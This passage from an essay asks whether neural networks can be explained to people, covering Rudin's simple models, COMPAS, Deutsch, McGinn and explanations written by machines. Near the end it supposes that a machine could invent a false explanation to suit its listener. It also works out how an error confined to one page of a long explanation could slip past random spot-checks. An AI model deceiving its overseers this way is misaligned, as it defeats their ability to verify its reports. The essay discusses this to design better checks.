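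An approximate account may also be enough. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an essay on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of a car's differential, the gears that let the outer wheel turn faster than the inner one in a bend. An account of the gears can't predict everything a simulation of every atom could, such as when a worn tooth will slip. But it predicts precisely how the gears turn when they mesh properly, and people know when the account stops applying.

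An explanation of a neural network may be right 99.9% of the time without showing which cases it gets wrong. KataGo's blind spot showed how an opponent can exploit such cases, and Gross's team had to assume the worst possible outcome for them in its shortest proofs.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts approximate explanations, since one that matches a machine 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. In a 2019 paper, she urged people making important decisions to use simple models from the start. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. It can use more than 130 pieces of information.

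Rudin and her colleagues found a rule that was about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Anyone can check how the rule applies to a particular defendant and object to its use of age and sex.

Rudin argues that such simple models are often available. When many models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is simple. This argument is most convincing for data such as criminal or credit records, where each variable already has a clear meaning and no model predicts very accurately. There is much less evidence for it in weather forecasting, Go or language, where nobody has found a simple model that can compete with the best networks. The rule for arrests doesn't explain how COMPAS works, although it may make COMPAS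 unnecessary.

### Whether intelligence is open to science

Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence is understandable in principle because it is a natural phenomenon like any other. People once believed chemistry and physics could never explain life. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote approvingly of a "vital principle", but biologists later proved him wrong.

Another argument for the existence of a human-sized explanation is based on regularities. Fire burns in similar ways in many places, which suggested that there was something general to learn about it, as there isn't with last week's lottery numbers. The kind of brain that evolved when people were making stone axes later designed nuclear reactors, so it can't consist only of separate tricks for separate tasks. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke word for word several times, which suggests that a stable process in the brain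 produces it.

Salamon and colleagues concluded in 2010 that similar evidence only weakly favoured an intelligible theory of intelligence. Complex learning evolved separately in octopuses, crows and primates, which suggests that it doesn't depend on an unlikely series of special solutions. They also noted that a general-purpose learning program can be written in 100 lines of code if computing power is unlimited. But human culture has advanced through many special techniques, such as potato farming, as well as general ones, such as the scientific method.

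Past scientific successes are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because a list of successes leaves out the problems nobody has solved. People remember vitalism, for example, because biologists went on to explain life without it. The argument from regularities is stronger, though it gives more reason to expect a general theory of intelligence than an explanation of any particular machine.

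Yudkowsky and Soares accept the distinction between understanding the principles behind a machine and being able to describe the whole machine. They say people understand all the principles behind Deep Blue, but that a short, complete description of a large language model may not exist, because the machinery for one behaviour could be spread over a thousand places. They compare this to a burning log. People may never be able to predict which piece of wood will become the first ember to float away, but they understand what fire is and can control it. A good theory of intelligence could therefore help people build a machine that is easier to understand, even if it didn't explain the ones they already have.

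### Deutsch and McGinn on the limits of human minds

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. He bases this partly on the fact that any general-purpose computer can run every program that another can, given enough time and memory. A person with enough paper can carry out the same steps. Deutsch concludes that a superhuman mind could surpass people only in speed and memory, both of which people can increase with machines.

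The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks human minds can't grasp some truths. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. A monkey will never grasp what an electron is, and McGinn sees no reason to assume that human minds are free of such limits. He thinks the link between the brain and consciousness has a natural explanation that people can't reach. Whether something is essentially opaque, in Humphreys's sense, also depends on what kind of being is trying to understand it.

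Deutsch still has to explain how running a program leads to understanding it, since a nine-year-old can do long multiplication without understanding why it works. His claim also covers only things that have an explanation. He can't tell researchers in advance whether a particular network has one short enough to use, or how long it would take to find.

McGinn needs a convincing example of something that has an explanation people could never grasp, even with help. An unsolved problem isn't enough, because Kelvin's contemporaries could have made the same argument about life. The comparison with monkeys is also imperfect, because people use writing and mathematics, which monkeys lack, to reason about things they can't picture, such as spaces with a hundred dimensions.

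Yampolskiy offers two arguments that might help McGinn. One is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can't fully understand a mind with many more. But a mechanical counter with 100 digits has 10¹⁰⁰ states, and a child can understand how it works without picturing them all. The other is that some concepts might require an IQ above 250, which nobody has ever had. But IQ scores compare people with one another, so it is unclear what requiring such a score would mean.

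The grandmasters' partial success in learning AlphaZero's ideas slightly favours Deutsch's view, but it is weak evidence about whether people could understand what a more capable machine might discover in physics.

### Explanations supplied by machines

If people can't find an explanation, a machine might find one for them. Yampolskiy expects such explanations to be either accurate and too complex to follow, or simple and misleading, like telling a child that storks bring babies. A capable machine could also invent a false explanation to suit its listener.

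Cheng thinks machines can't solve the problem. One reason Cheng gives is that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently complex system can't fully describe itself. But the theorem is about which statements a system of axioms can prove. It doesn't prevent a program from containing a full description of itself, and programmers have written many short programs that print their own code.

Cheng also objects that if a larger machine explains a smaller one, someone must then explain the larger machine. This would be a serious problem if people had to take the explanation on trust, but they can often test it directly. For example, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and Tigges's team tested those descriptions without needing an explanation of the agents.

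An explanation that only another machine can follow could still be useful, even though it doesn't give people an account of the method. For example, a second machine might use it to predict when the first will fail, and people could check those predictions against what happened. They would then be relying on the second machine's track record instead of understanding the first machine themselves.

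If a person can follow the explanation, it doesn't matter that a machine wrote it. Students learn calculus from someone else, and they understand it if they can use it on problems that weren't in the textbook.

Explanations that people can check only in parts are harder to judge. Suppose a machine explains a network in 1,000 pages and people check 50 of them at random. If 50 of the 1,000 pages contain a serious mistake, the chance of finding at least one is about 93%. If only one page is wrong, the chance is 5%, so a machine could usually deceive the checkers by confining the error to a single page. Even if people check every page, they may miss a mistake in how the pages fit together.

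A group can understand something that no member understands completely. Mathematicians probably understand the proof of the classification of finite simple groups this way, but some of them can explain how its main parts depend on one another. If a thousand people each check one page of a machine's explanation, there may be no one who can give them such an overview.

One way to test the checkers' understanding is to take away the machine that wrote the explanation. With only the explanation and each other's help, they would have to predict what the network will do in cases someone else has chosen, including what will change if an engineer removes one of its parts.
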